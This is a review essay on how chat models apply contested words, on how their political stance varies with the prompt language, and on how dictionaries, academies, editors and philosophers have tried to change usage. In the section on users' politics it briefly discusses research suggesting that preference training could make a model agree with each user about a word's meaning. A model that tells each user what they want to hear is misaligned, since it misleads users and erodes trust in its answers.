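*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tests whether a model labels the same material differently when given different definitions of a concept. Its prompts contain 25 definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, drawn from the rulebooks that social scientists use to classify events and texts. Five of the definitions are for "protest". The researchers also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice, to separate the effect of a new definition from that of new wording. A test like this can show whether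 a model will apply a user's concept when told what it is, but not which concept the model applies when the user just writes "protest".

Several studies have looked at whether a model's politics change with the language of the prompt. The largest, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models from nine developers in the United States, France, China, Canada and South Korea. Each model wrote about 14 topics, including immigration, gender and democracy, in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, it wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

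The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each model's favourable passages from its hostile ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. Because each model's own one-sided writing set the ends of the scale, the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what a neutral article on immigration looks like in Thai or Greek.

The neutral passages varied in position, with 62% of the systematic variation related to the language of the prompt, 26% to the topic alone and 12% to the model. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the widest gap between languages was on democracy. The pattern was similar across companies, and each model's results had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten models.

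The shared pattern suggests a shared cause, such as how people write about these topics in each language. If so, the models are partly following usage, and Thai and English readers get different "neutral" articles because speakers of their languages frame the subject differently. But the wording could have produced some of the pattern, because the researchers translated one set of English phrases into the other 15 languages and gave every model the same translations. Swapping synonyms within a language moved the neutral position by 0.163 units on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

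The systematic variation was also only 12% of the total. The other 88% was among passages that the same model wrote in the same language and on the same topic, in response to differently worded requests. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's overall stance.

On this measure, differences between countries' models must fall within the small share that depends on the model. But Amayuelas and colleagues cite research by Buyl and colleagues that used other measures and found ideological differences between models from different regions, as well as between prompt languages. They also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that is closer to a dispute over a word. Models gave different answers about who owns a disputed territory depending on the language of the question.

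In a second test, Amayuelas and colleagues had an AI judge compare how well each model argued the two sides of a topic. The judge found 14.5% of the pairs of arguments uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs in all 11 models, and the judge found that the favourable side received more help 11.5 times as often as the hostile side. "Favourable" means in favour of whatever the prompt named, such as environmental policies, so it doesn't always match one end of the political spectrum. Other AI judges found fewer uneven pairs but agreed on which topics had the most.

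Questionnaires produce mixed results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, a well-known political quiz in English, Spanish and French. The models' positions shifted enough between languages to affect comparisons between models. The paper also cites a study that found very few significant differences between languages. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tests 15 models in five languages spoken in Western Europe, but first sets aside models whose answers aren't robust. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the wording of a request mattered a lot, so this precaution could remove much of the apparent disagreement between languages.

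All these studies measure the stance of a text or answers to a quiz. A model could write equally balanced articles about immigration in two languages and still count different people as "refugees" in each.

A user's politics could also affect how a model uses a word. Wu and colleagues describe research on Claude, GPT and Llama models from 2023 in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings. Preference training on such ratings would teach a model to agree with its user, perhaps even about what a word means. It might tell a police officer that breaking the bank's windows was violent and tell a protester that it wasn't. The model would in a sense be following usage, but each user would think that everyone else used the word as they did. The research covered older models and agreement in general, rather than agreement about word meanings, so this remains a possibility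 to test.

### Gendered language and dialect

Gender is a hard case for a model that tries to follow usage, because speakers disagree about the categories, and a definition of "woman" that some accept will seem wrong to others. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) describes a "folk understanding" in which everyone is permanently either a man or a woman because of their body. It contrasts this with the view of gender theorists such as Judith Butler that language helps create those categories.

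When a prompt states a character's gender, ChatGPT appears to write the character accordingly. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), researchers used four prompts about a main character, ten times each, and described the character as a woman, a man, a non-binary person or simply a person. ChatGPT consistently used "she" for the women and "they" for the non-binary characters. It gave the women conventionally feminine Western names, such as Emma, Sarah and Emily, and gave the non-binary characters mostly neutral ones, with Alex, Taylor and Jordan appearing 29 times in total. One response about a woman described "a sea of gender-based obstacles that sought to erode her confidence".

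The pronouns fit a policy of following the user's terms, but they aren't neutral, since some English speakers object to "they" for one named person. The model supplied the names and obstacles, having learned what usually goes with "woman" in its training text. The researchers never asked ChatGPT who counts as a woman. A model could always use the requested pronoun and still give either side's definition when asked.

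Models also have to pick a variety of English. *Section 7* lists Commonwealth spellings among the habits of Claude Mythos Preview, which is an odd default for a Californian company's model. The model produced the list itself after reading staff discussions of its behaviour, so the habit still needs to be confirmed by measurement. If the list is accurate, the model was giving American readers spellings such as "colour", and the summary doesn't indicate that anyone at Anthropic had asked for them.

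## What dictionaries and language academies have managed to change

Developers can make a chat model use a word less often, at least in one product. Getting people to change their own usage is harder, and academies, dictionary makers and grammarians have been trying for centuries. Their results give some idea of whether language models could change how people use words. They also matter for models meant only to follow existing usage, because readers treated dictionaries as sets of rules even when the makers said they were only recording usage.

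### Swift, Johnson and the hope of fixing English

The writer Jonathan Swift asked for a society to reform English in *A Proposal for correcting, improving and ascertaining the English Tongue*, a 1712 open letter to Britain's chief minister. The society would follow the example of the French, whose academy dated from 1635. Its members, chosen for their qualifications, would throw out some words, correct others and then fix the language "for ever". New words could still come in, but no word the society had approved should ever go out of use. Swift thought an imperfect language was better than one that kept changing, because change would eventually make good authors unreadable.

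Nobody set up the society Swift proposed. He particularly disliked forms such as "disturb'd" and "rebuk'd", in which poets dropped a vowel to save a syllable. Writers have since put the "e" back, as he wanted, but English speakers still leave out the syllable. The French example was also weaker than he suggested. Swift himself complained that La Bruyère, a celebrated French author, used many words that had not appeared in any common dictionary before his time.

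In the 1747 plan for his English dictionary, Samuel Johnson named fixing the language as one great aim and called all change an evil in itself. But in his *Preface to the Dictionary* (1755), he wrote that a lexicographer who expected to "embalm his language" deserved as much ridicule as someone selling an elixir of long life. Academies had tried to keep out unwanted words, yet French had visibly changed under its academy's supervision. Johnson blamed causes that no academy could stop, above all trade with foreigners and the translation of their books.

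He now described lexicographers as people who "do not form, but register the language". His own methods didn't quite fit that description, and he still hoped to slow the changes he couldn't prevent. He took his examples mainly from authors before 1660, whom he considered purer, and with a few exceptions he left out living writers. He also omitted much of the vocabulary of labourers and merchants, because he thought it too short-lived to count as part of the language. Anyone who records usage has to make choices like these, including a developer who selects training data so that a model will follow existing usage.

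### Webster's spellings and *Webster's Third*

Noah Webster wanted Americans to have their own standard of English, and in dictionaries of 1806 and 1828 he promoted spellings such as "color" and "center", which are now normal in American English. Others he favoured, such as "tung" for "tongue" and "wimmen" for "women", never caught on. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt ordered government printers to use 300 simplified spellings, including "thru" and "tho". Newspapers mocked the order, Congress objected, and he withdrew it within months.

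Philip Gove, the editor of *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* (1961), believed that a dictionary should describe usage rather than prescribe it. The previous edition had labelled "ain't" dialectal or illiterate. Gove's entry noted that many people disapproved of the word and that it was more common in less educated speech, but that many cultivated speakers in most parts of the country used it.

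Newspapers reported that the dictionary had approved "ain't", and critics accused Gove of neglecting his duty. In 1969 a rival publisher released the *American Heritage Dictionary*, whose panel of about a hundred writers and other public figures voted on disputed usage.

Both editions of Webster's had included "ain't", so readers were reacting to the softer label. They had expected a ruling on whether the word was correct, and they took the lack of one as permission to use it. A developer whose model follows usage should expect the same reaction and has fewer ways to prevent it. Gove could print a note beside the word that many people disapproved of it, but when a model calls a protest "violent" in a one-sentence summary, the reader can't tell that other speakers would disagree.

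### How fast usage changes under an academy, a dictionary or nobody

These episodes show that authorities sometimes succeed, but they don't show how much of the change the authorities caused. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) tried to measure this using Google's collection of about 5 million scanned books from 1800 to 2008. It tracked 2,541 cases in which one form replaced another in Spanish or American English.

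In 23 cases, the Royal Spanish Academy had ordered a new spelling. In 1815, for example, it replaced "quando" ("when") with "cuando". The academy was founded in 1713, has official responsibility for the language, and now also works with AI companies. In another 900 cases, dictionaries had promoted American spellings such as "center". In the rest, no authority had chosen between the competing forms. Spanish verbs, for instance, have two equivalent past subjunctive endings, "-ra" and "-se". Writers chose "-se" about 80% of the time in the early 1800s but only about 20% two centuries later, and researchers still can't fully explain why.

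Amato and colleagues described all these changes with one simple model. Let n(t) be the new form's share of all uses in year t. A proportion c of writers always use the old form. Of the others, a proportion γ do what the authority recommends, and the rest copy current usage, choosing each form as often as it already appears. The new form's share in the following year is then

n(t + 1) = (1 − c)[(1 − γ)n(t) + γ]

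When no authority took a side, the researchers assumed that the committed writers favoured the new form instead, and γ was close to zero. In every version, the distance between the new form's share and its final level is multiplied each year by (1 − c)(1 − γ). The last column gives the time needed to halve that distance, calculated from the fitted values.

| Change | Main promoter | γ | c | Time to cover half the distance |
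|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Spanish respellings | Academy | 0.2 | 0.006 | 3 years |
| 900 American spellings | Dictionaries | 0.02 | 0.003 | 30 years |
| "Sólo" for "solo" ("only") | Writers | 0.003 | 0.02 | 30 years |
| "-ra" for "-se" in 1,571 verbs | Nobody | about 0 | 0.005 | 140 years |
| 46 American expressions, such as "garbage" for "rubbish" | Nobody | about 0 | 0.002 | 350 years |

By these figures, the academy had ten times the influence of the dictionaries. Its spellings took over at about the same speed in 1815 as in 1954, whether the word was common or rare.

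The contrast probably overstates the academy's influence. On average, the new spellings already made up 42% of uses in the year of the ruling, so the academy was often backing a form that many writers had adopted. Amato and colleagues also studied only changes that took place, so their data exclude Webster's "tung" and any academy ruling that writers ignored. In 1990, for example, the French academy approved simplified spellings such as "ognon" for "oignon" ("onion") but let people keep the old ones. Many did, and when schoolbook publishers announced in 2016 that they would switch, there was a public outcry.

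The evidence for the dictionaries' influence is weaker still. For Spanish, the researchers lined up the words by the date of the academy's ruling. For American English, they used the year in which each new spelling overtook the British one, which could be any time between 1800 and 2000. That procedure doesn't link any change to the publication of a dictionary. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours", which is hard to explain if writers were looking up a rule. "Sólo" spread just as fast as the American spellings, mainly because some writers insisted on the accent. The academy added it to its dictionary only in 1956, then withdrew it in 2010.

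Spelling is also the part of a language that authorities can change most easily. The Dutch government issued an official spelling in 1804 and an official grammar in 1805, and had schools teach both. Rutten, Krogull and Schoemaker (2020), in *Implementation and acceptance of national language policy*, found that the spelling rules strongly influenced what people wrote. The grammar had mixed results. It prescribed the genitive case, which had largely disappeared from speech centuries earlier. The feminine and plural genitive forms, which people still often wrote, became more common, but the masculine and neuter forms were already rare and kept declining.

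### Grammar books and copy editors

Nineteenth-century English grammarians had no government backing, and their advice had little effect. Anderwald, in *Get, get-constructions and the get-passive in 19th-century English*, compared criticism of "get" in 258 British and North American grammar books with the word's frequency in a large collection of American texts. In the 1830s, half of the grammars criticised the word. Across the century, grammarians objected to almost every use of it. One corrected "I got there" to "I arrived", and another changed "I got up" to "I rose".

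In the texts, "get" went from 36 uses per 100,000 words in the 1810s to 111 in the 1890s and 248 in the 1940s. Anderwald found that its rise paused or slowed about ten years after each of three peaks in criticism, and that later growth more than made up for the delay each time. Even this small effect is uncertain. The rate fell from 61 to 58 after the first peak, in the 1830s, but after the second, in the 1860s, it rose by 15, the same as in the decade before, and the slowdown appears only in the fiction.

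A second case is the progressive passive, as in "the summary is being read" (Linguistics Research Digest, *The truth about grammar books*, 2014). The construction emerged in the late eighteenth century, and few others annoyed grammarians as much. *Measuring the success of prescriptivism* (Anderwald, 2014) nevertheless found that their comments had no significant influence on nineteenth-century American English. In the 1950s, by contrast, prescriptive advice had "massive effects" on the language of American newspapers. The likely reason is that newspapers had copy editors, who could apply a rule to every article before it was printed, whereas grammarians could only hope that readers would remember it.

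The best evidence that editing can change usage comes from one magazine, *Scientific American*. In a clause that identifies which thing the writer means, English allows either "the book which impressed me" or "the book that impressed me". In 1926 the British lexicographer Henry Fowler suggested reserving "that" for such clauses, and American style guides later took up the idea. In *Half a century of relative monitoring*, Olofsson and students at the University of Gothenburg counted the choices in issues from 1951 to 1991 to find out when the magazine had adopted it.

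In both December 1958 and January 1959, writers in the magazine used "which" in 61% of the relative clauses where the pronoun was the subject and referred to a thing. By the first issue of 1960 this had fallen below 5%, with most of the drop in the first four months of 1959. In 1961 the magazine used "that" in 99% of such clauses, compared with 37% in other American scientific writing that year. The only exceptions were two sentences in which "that" would have been awkward, one because it would have produced "that that".

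No academy has come close to that speed, but the editors changed only what appeared in their magazine. Olofsson expected contributors to adopt the house style gradually, since they knew the editors would impose it anyway, and expected readers to conclude that good explanatory prose looked like this. He acknowledged that such long-term effects are hard to demonstrate. The figures, like recent counts of "underscore" in scientific papers, don't show whether writers changed their habits or had their text edited.

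The rule spread well beyond one magazine. *Which-hunting and the hegemony of style guides* (2015), a summary from the Linguistic Society of America, describes a study by Lars Hinrichs, Benedikt Szmrecsanyi and Axel Bohmann. They examined 16,868 such clauses from British and American publications. Half of the texts date from 1961 and half from 1991 or 1992. Writers shifted strongly from "which" to "that" over those thirty years, and Americans led the change.

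The shift could have happened without any style guide, because people usually say "that" in conversation, and written English was becoming less formal. Language Log's *Which-hunting* reports that in Google's scanned books, "which" after a noun began to decline relative to "that" around 1959, the year Strunk and White's popular guide *The Elements of Style* came out. But for much of the century, writers had also been using fewer relative clauses of several kinds, including ones the rule doesn't cover.

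In *Which-hunting and the Standard English relative clause*, Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi looked for the influence of style guides by measuring how closely each text followed other common rules, including preferring the active voice, not splitting infinitives and not ending a clause with a preposition. If writers were obeying style guides in general, texts with more "that" should have followed these rules more closely too. In the final study, those texts followed only the active-voice rule more closely. Writers who preferred "that" were more likely than others to end a clause with a preposition.

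Preferring "that", avoiding the passive and ending a clause with a preposition all make prose less formal. The researchers conclude that prescription works best when it recommends the more informal option, which explains why the advice on "that" succeeded and the campaign against "get" failed. Editors who control the text can enforce formal options too. While *Scientific American* was imposing the informal "that", it still insisted on the formal "the universe in which we live" over "the universe we live in", with almost no exceptions.

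Grammar checkers can't explain much of the wider shift to "that", because few writers had one in 1991. Olofsson first suspected that they explained the magazine's unusual style, since they object to "which" in relative clauses unless a comma comes before it. He dropped the idea when the change turned out to date from 1959. A reader of Language Log blamed American word processors for the later spread of "that" in Britain, but the reader's only evidence was a memory of a 1990s newspaper review.

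A checker has some of an editor's power because it flags words even when the writer doesn't look them up, but the writer can ignore it. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to give the checker to some writers and not to others, then compare what both groups write without it.

### Two new words: "hen" and "Latinx"

Most of these authorities chose between two forms that people already used, while campaigners for the Swedish pronoun "hen" and the English word "Latinx" wanted people to adopt new words.

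The Swedish pronoun "hen" is a gender-neutral alternative to "hon" ("she") and "han" ("he"). Linguists had suggested it decades earlier, but most Swedes first met it in 2012, when its use in a children's book set off a national argument. The psychologist Marie Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues surveyed Swedes from 2012 to 2015. In 2012 a majority disliked the word, but by 2014 attitudes were clearly more favourable. People also used it more, though use grew less than approval. The Swedish Academy added "hen" to its word list in 2015, after most of the change in attitudes and use.

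Merriam-Webster added "Latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", to its dictionary in 2018, but this evidently did little to persuade Hispanic adults in the United States to accept the word. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 23% of them had heard of it and 3% used it for themselves. In 2023, 47% had heard of it, but only 4% used it for themselves. Three-quarters of those who knew the word said that people shouldn't use it for the Hispanic or Latino population.

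"Hen" and "Latinx" were both new, gender-neutral and politically contested, so something else must explain their different results. "Hen" fits the pattern of "hon" and "han", and Swedes who adopted it could go on using the older pronouns for everyone else. It also gave Swedish a convenient pronoun for a person of unknown gender, which the language had lacked. Adopting "Latinx" means accepting a new name for one's own group, often from outsiders, when people already have names they use for themselves. Its ending is also awkward to pronounce in Spanish.

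The comparison is limited because a pronoun and the name of an ethnic group have different functions, and the surveys asked different questions. But the figures for "Latinx" are useful on their own, since the number of people who had heard of the word doubled and almost none of them started using it. A chat model that used a disputed name in millions of conversations would make the name familiar, but its users might still refuse to say it.

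### Which conditions for success chat models meet

The most successful authorities controlled an editing step. *Scientific American* needed about a year to impose a rule that grammar books alone would probably never have established. It also helped if the change took writers little effort. "Cuando" differs from "quando" by one letter, and "that" was already the normal word in speech, but a writer who gave up "get" had to find a different verb for almost every sentence. Finally, it helped if nobody's identity depended on the old form. Identity hindered the adoption of "Latinx", but few Spaniards can have felt that "quando" was part of who they were, and American patriotism may even have favoured "color" over "colour".

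These conditions come from a few cases, and researchers often chose those cases because usage had changed. No single condition guarantees success. Avoiding "which" in restrictive clauses was easy and threatened nobody's identity, but the rule took decades to spread outside closely edited publications.

Chat models meet the first condition more fully than any earlier authority. A model that drafts or revises people's text acts as a copy editor in every field at once. Its version is often final, since the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually left it unchanged. But like a copy editor, a model can replace "which" in everything a person writes without changing how they speak, unless they pick up the new habit from reading.

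It also takes less effort to follow a model's word choices than a dictionary's. A writer has to look up the dictionary's rule, but a chat model's recommended word is already on the page, and only a writer who wants a different one has to make an effort. This is the most important difference between the two. People consult a dictionary when they are in doubt about a word, but they ask a model for a finished text and may never think about most of the words in it.

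The equation that Amato and colleagues used gives a rough idea of what that could mean. Suppose that a model writes a tenth of all new text, about the share of English web pages that the Pew Research Center's detector flagged in mid-2026, and that it always uses the newer of two forms. The model then takes the place of the committed writers, with c equal to 0.1, five times the highest value in the table. If everyone else copies current usage, the older form's share halves in about six and a half years. That is slower than the change to the Spanish academy's respellings but much faster than the change to the American spellings.

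Real models would probably have less influence than this. The calculation assumes that they all favour the same form for years. The Spanish academy has required "cuando" since 1815, whereas OpenAI's models stopped favouring "delve" within about three years. Models also adapt to a user's wording, which no dictionary does. And the equation leaves out people who avoid a word because it sounds like AI.

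So chat models meet the third condition only for words that nobody associates with AI or with a political side. "Mug" and "cup" qualify, as do most of the small word choices in a paragraph. A word stops qualifying once the public starts to associate it with AI.

The influence of earlier authorities was usually visible. Critics could quote Gove's entry for "ain't", and scholars at Gothenburg could compare their manuscripts with the printed articles and complain when American journals had changed "which" to "that". Someone who asks a model for a first draft has no earlier version to compare it with. Even a consistent preference is easy to miss, as it was for nearly all the players in the guessing game with cups and mugs. A model's influence is therefore harder to resist than an academy's, and harder for the public to debate.

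Swift thought that the Bible and the Book of Common Prayer had done more than anything else to keep older English understandable, because ordinary people heard them in church every week. They influenced usage through constant repetition of wording that stayed the same for generations, not through rules. Their influence was more like a chat model's than any academy's has been.

Nearly all of the measurements concern spelling, grammar or the choice between two words for the same thing. A Spaniard who switched from "quando" to "cuando" still meant "when", and an editor who replaced "which" with "that" did not change the sentence's meaning. A developer who wanted people to stop calling broken windows "violence" would be asking them to change which events they apply the word to, and the record of academies and style guides provides very little evidence about whether that can work.

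## Philosophical work on changing concepts deliberately

Conceptual engineers try to change what people apply a word to, which most academies and style guides do not. *Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter, 2025) follows earlier philosophers in dividing the work into four steps: describe the existing concept, judge whether it falls short, design a better one, and get the right people to use it. Philosophers have put most of their effort into the first three steps. For the fourth, they have seldom done more than publish a proposal in an academic journal.

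### Explication and the redefinition of "planet"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described one of the standard methods, which he called explication, in a 1950 book on probability. It means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that works better in a theory. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday concept included both whales and herring. That suited fishmongers, but biologists could state few general laws about such a group, so they adopted a narrower concept, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water.

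Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2016) sets out Carnap's procedure for replacing an old concept with a new one. The first step is to make the old concept as clear as possible by choosing one meaning of the word and listing cases where it plainly does or doesn't apply. The second is to state rules for the new concept in the terms of the theory that will use it. Carnap judged the result by four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place where that matters, more exact, and fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. If two candidates did well on all three, he preferred the simpler one.

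Carnap's criteria are all matters of degree, and they can conflict. Excluding whales made the concept of a fish more fruitful but less like the old one. There is also no single correct replacement for a concept, because the choice depends on the theory it will be used in. A researcher who studies injuries might explicate "violence" as harm to people, while one who studies riots might include broken windows, and both could meet the criteria. The criteria give much less guidance to a chat model summarising the news, because its readers don't share a theory in which the word will be used.

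In a more recent case, the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006. Astronomers had discovered objects beyond Neptune that the old concept did not clearly include or exclude. A draft of 16 August counted anything that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a planet's satellite, and has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round. This definition would have included Pluto. The version the Union adopted on 24 August required a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with other objects.

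The new concept of a planet did fairly well by Carnap's criteria, though a few prominent critics still reject it. It separates the eight bodies that dominate their orbits from the many that don't. Because the resolution dealt only with the Solar System, the definition read on its own excludes planets around other stars, but astronomers still call them planets.

The public has been slower to adopt the astronomers' 2006 redefinition of "planet". The *Oxford English Dictionary* now lists Pluto as a planet only "until 2006", but Landes and Reuter estimate that in December 2022, 60% to 80% of the British and American users of the survey site they recruited from still had the older concept. After sixteen years, the astronomers had persuaded only a minority of these users, even though they had expert authority and the change threatened nobody's way of life.

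### Haslanger's definition of "woman"

*Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) has a political aim as well as a theoretical one. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, asked what purpose the concept of "woman" should serve, rather than what people ordinarily mean by the word or which group it in fact picks out. She answered that the concept should help in the fight against injustice. She thought that everyday ideas of gender tend to obscure social positions, making inequalities produced by society seem biological.

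Under her definition, a person is a woman if (1) other people regularly see or imagine the person as having bodily features that suggest a female's role in reproduction, (2) the dominant beliefs of the society treat those features as a reason for the person to occupy a subordinate position, and (3) these two facts help keep the person subordinate in some respect, such as income, law or politics. Her definition of "man" has the same form, with privilege in place of subordination.

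A Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s are both women by this definition, even though their societies treated them very differently. Someone can be a woman without a female body, if others take her to have one. A female whom nobody treated as subordinate on these grounds would not be a woman. Haslanger accepts this, and hopes feminism will bring about a day when there are no more women, meaning that nobody occupies that subordinate position. She doesn't claim that hers is the only acceptable definition.

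Whether the proposal succeeds depends on whether it helps people identify and reduce the injustice. Haslanger also gives two conditions for taking over an everyday word. The new meaning should preserve the word's central functions, for example by helping to explain the things people already use it to describe. The change should be politically acceptable, which depends on its goals, its side effects and the values behind it.

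People who share those values can still disagree about the definition. *Meaning change and changing meaning* (Koslow, 2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Katharine Jenkins that "woman" should mean a person with a female gender identity, so that it includes transgender women. If everyone around a transgender woman takes her for a man, she is a woman by Jenkins's definition but not by Haslanger's. A developer who decided to redefine the word to promote justice would still have to choose between their definitions.

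### Whether a new concept changes the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method in 1963. According to Thomasson's *Conceptual engineering* (2021), Strawson accepted that exact concepts help scientists, but argued that philosophical problems usually arise from everyday concepts, so someone who answers them with a different concept has changed the subject. Haslanger's definition of "woman" illustrates the objection, because it counts only oppressed people as women. If someone asks whether all women are oppressed, the answer under her definition is trivially yes, which doesn't tell them what they wanted to know.

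Haslanger replies that everyday concepts are vague and that people use the words for them in different ways, so it is often unclear where explaining a concept ends and changing the subject begins. She thinks that if the aim is to find a concept that serves a purpose, the choice of word is mainly a practical question and sometimes a political one. The philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that a topic is broader than the exact meaning of a word, so people who began to count cyberattacks as acts of war would still be talking about war, as long as the change stayed within certain limits.

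Thomasson points out that reformers are trying to solve different problems. A concept may lead to paradoxes, as "truth" does, or it may fail to serve its purpose. Doctors once needed only a rough concept of death, but they need a precise one now that artificial respiration and organ transplants exist. A pejorative may serve its purpose too well, by encouraging people to treat a group badly. In each case, replacing the old concept addresses the problem because the concept is part of the cause.

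These replies work best when the reformer announces the new definition, as Haslanger did. If someone asks a chat model whether a protest was violent and it answers "no", they will probably conclude that nobody broke any windows. An answer based on an unstated, narrower concept of violence would change the subject.

### Whether anyone can change a shared meaning

Philosophers call the difficulty of getting people to use a better concept the "implementation problem", and some doubt that it has a solution. Cappelen holds that a word's meaning depends partly on facts that no speaker fully knows, such as how people first introduced the word, how it passed between speakers and how they have used it since. He concludes that meanings change in ways that are "inscrutable" and "out of our control".

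Max Deutsch presents the problem as a dilemma, which Henne reconstructs in *The Practical Implementation Challenge*. The dilemma relies on the difference between what a word means in the shared language and what one speaker means by it. A patient who complains of arthritis in the thigh may mean some kind of pain there, but "arthritis" still means inflammation of the joints, so the complaint is false. According to Deutsch, reformers who want to change a shared meaning can do little more than use the word as if it already had the new one. A few people using "dog" to mean cats would not change the word's shared meaning, and nobody knows what more they would have to do. Reformers could instead introduce a technical term, or persuade some colleagues to mean something new by an old word. This is feasible, but Deutsch considers it trivial because philosophers have always done it.

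Thomasson replies that Cappelen's account makes meaning more mysterious than necessary. She treats words as cultural artefacts, which have functions and norms of use like other things people make. Speakers enforce these norms by correcting one another. For example, if a four-year-old asks for toast and then complains that it is toasted, an adult can explain what the word means. Norms for words can change much as other social norms do, and people sometimes change social norms on purpose.

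Henne argues that Deutsch's dilemma depends on separating meaning from use. If a word's meaning instead comes from the norms people follow when they draw conclusions from it and correct each other's conclusions, a reformer who changes those norms thereby changes the meaning. Changing the norms is still hard, so Henne advises reformers to start from a problem people actually have, work from the bottom up, explain the change clearly, and preserve most of what people already infer from the word. Afterwards, people have to hold each other to the new usage, with the support of some institutional or intellectual authority.

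David Chalmers takes a position between the sceptics and the optimists. He thinks that designing and evaluating concepts is fairly manageable, and that getting a whole community to adopt one is difficult but possible. He also distinguishes giving an old word a new meaning from coining a new word. The distinction matters because a word's established meaning can interfere with the new one.

The historical examples favour Henne and Chalmers over Deutsch. Landes and Reuter mention the new concept of a planet, the distinction between sex and gender, and psychiatry's renaming of "gross stress reaction" as "post-traumatic stress disorder". None of these came from philosophers who call themselves conceptual engineers. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, add the nineteenth- and twentieth-century campaigns to include sexual assault by a spouse in the concept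 of rape. These campaigns are the closest precedent for a change to "violence", because they sought to extend a serious moral word to acts it had not covered. But the campaigners argued in public for decades, and changes in the law gave the new usage an authority that a software company lacks.

A developer can also set aside much of the philosophical dispute. If most English speakers stopped calling broken windows "violence", news reports and political arguments would change, whether or not Deutsch agreed that the word's true meaning had changed.

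### Why some proposals fail or backfire

Koslow also sets the theory of meaning aside, and asks which uses of a word are likely to catch on. She argues that usage settles where communicative pressures balance, as the sales of a product do in a market. "Shore", for example, once meant only the tidal zone where boats run aground. When people began going to the beach for leisure, they came to call the whole beach the shore. This needed no campaign, because the new use was convenient for speakers and clear enough for listeners to understand.

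A proposed meaning faces the same pressures. It has to be useful in the conversations where people use the word, and Koslow thinks the proposals most attractive to philosophers usually aren't. Haslanger's definition may help someone explain inequality, but it is less useful to someone who mentions the woman next door and just wants the listener to know which neighbour they mean.

Koslow accepts that deliberate change is possible. She notes that "disabled" has mostly replaced "handicapped", that less gendered terms have gradually replaced words like "housewife", and that "queer" has lost its negative connotations in many contexts. But the first two changes mainly replaced one word with another, and the third changed a word's tone, so none of them shows that campaigners can easily change which cases a word applies to.

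Reformers also do not have to wait for a new generation. According to McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025), speakers of all ages take part when a word changes meaning. Older speakers may take two or three years longer than younger ones to adopt the new meaning, but in some cases they adopt it first.

A proposal can also leave its supporters worse off. Gibbons describes several ways this happens in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, the simplest of which is confusion. Gibbons imagines a political philosopher who favours free markets and constitutional democracy and calls this position "neoliberalism", a term she has carefully defined. Because people already use the word in many conflicting ways, they may think she holds views she doesn't and pass the mistake on.

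Opponents can also exploit a new concept. The term "disinformation" is useful for distinguishing deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes, but politicians can also use it to discredit their critics. A third danger is that expanding a concept can make the people who use it less credible. Gibbons mentions "violence" and "harm" as words people have strong views about, but doesn't take a side on how to define them.

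Confusion is most likely when the old word keeps its old meaning for most people, so a reformer might prefer to coin a new word. *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical* describes experiments by Napolitano and Reuter showing that people hear "conspiracy theory" as a criticism, although many philosophers had treated it as neutral. The researchers proposed "conspiratorial explanation" as a neutral alternative instead of trying to remove the criticism from the familiar phrase. Koch, however, draws on psycholinguistic research to argue that there is always some reason to keep the original word when revising its meaning. The choice probably depends on whether the reformer wants to add a concept or get rid of one, since people who learn "conspiratorial explanation" can go on saying "conspiracy theory" as before.

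### Experiments on teaching people a revised concept

Landes and Reuter tested whether people keep a revised concept after being taught it. They chose "planet" and "dinosaur", which experts had already revised, because they thought it would be unethical to spread concepts that weren't in the participants' interests. Astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, and palaeontologists now count birds as dinosaurs, so dinosaurs are not extinct.

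Landes and Reuter recruited 730 people online to read about one of these changes. Half of the materials were texts of about 200 words, and the rest were longer and included pictures. Between about two hours and three days later, the participants could take what looked like an unrelated survey from a different account, with the important question hidden among others. Landes and Reuter call this a masked time-lagged design. It prevents people from giving the answer they think the researchers want. A comparison group of 361 people took only the second survey.

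Some participants chose the planets from a list that included Pluto, or the dinosaurs from a list that included a seagull. Others completed the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...", and the rest wrote down three characteristics that came to mind. The researchers counted answers that conflicted with the experts, such as "a planet" for Pluto or "extinct" for dinosaurs.

The teaching changed how people sorted the items on the list for both concepts (p < 0.001). On the other questions, answers that treated Pluto as a planet were about 20 percentage points less common among people who had read about it. But people who had read that birds are dinosaurs were not significantly less likely than the comparison group to describe dinosaurs as extinct. They could give the expert answer when they saw a seagull on a list, but the old idea still came to mind first.

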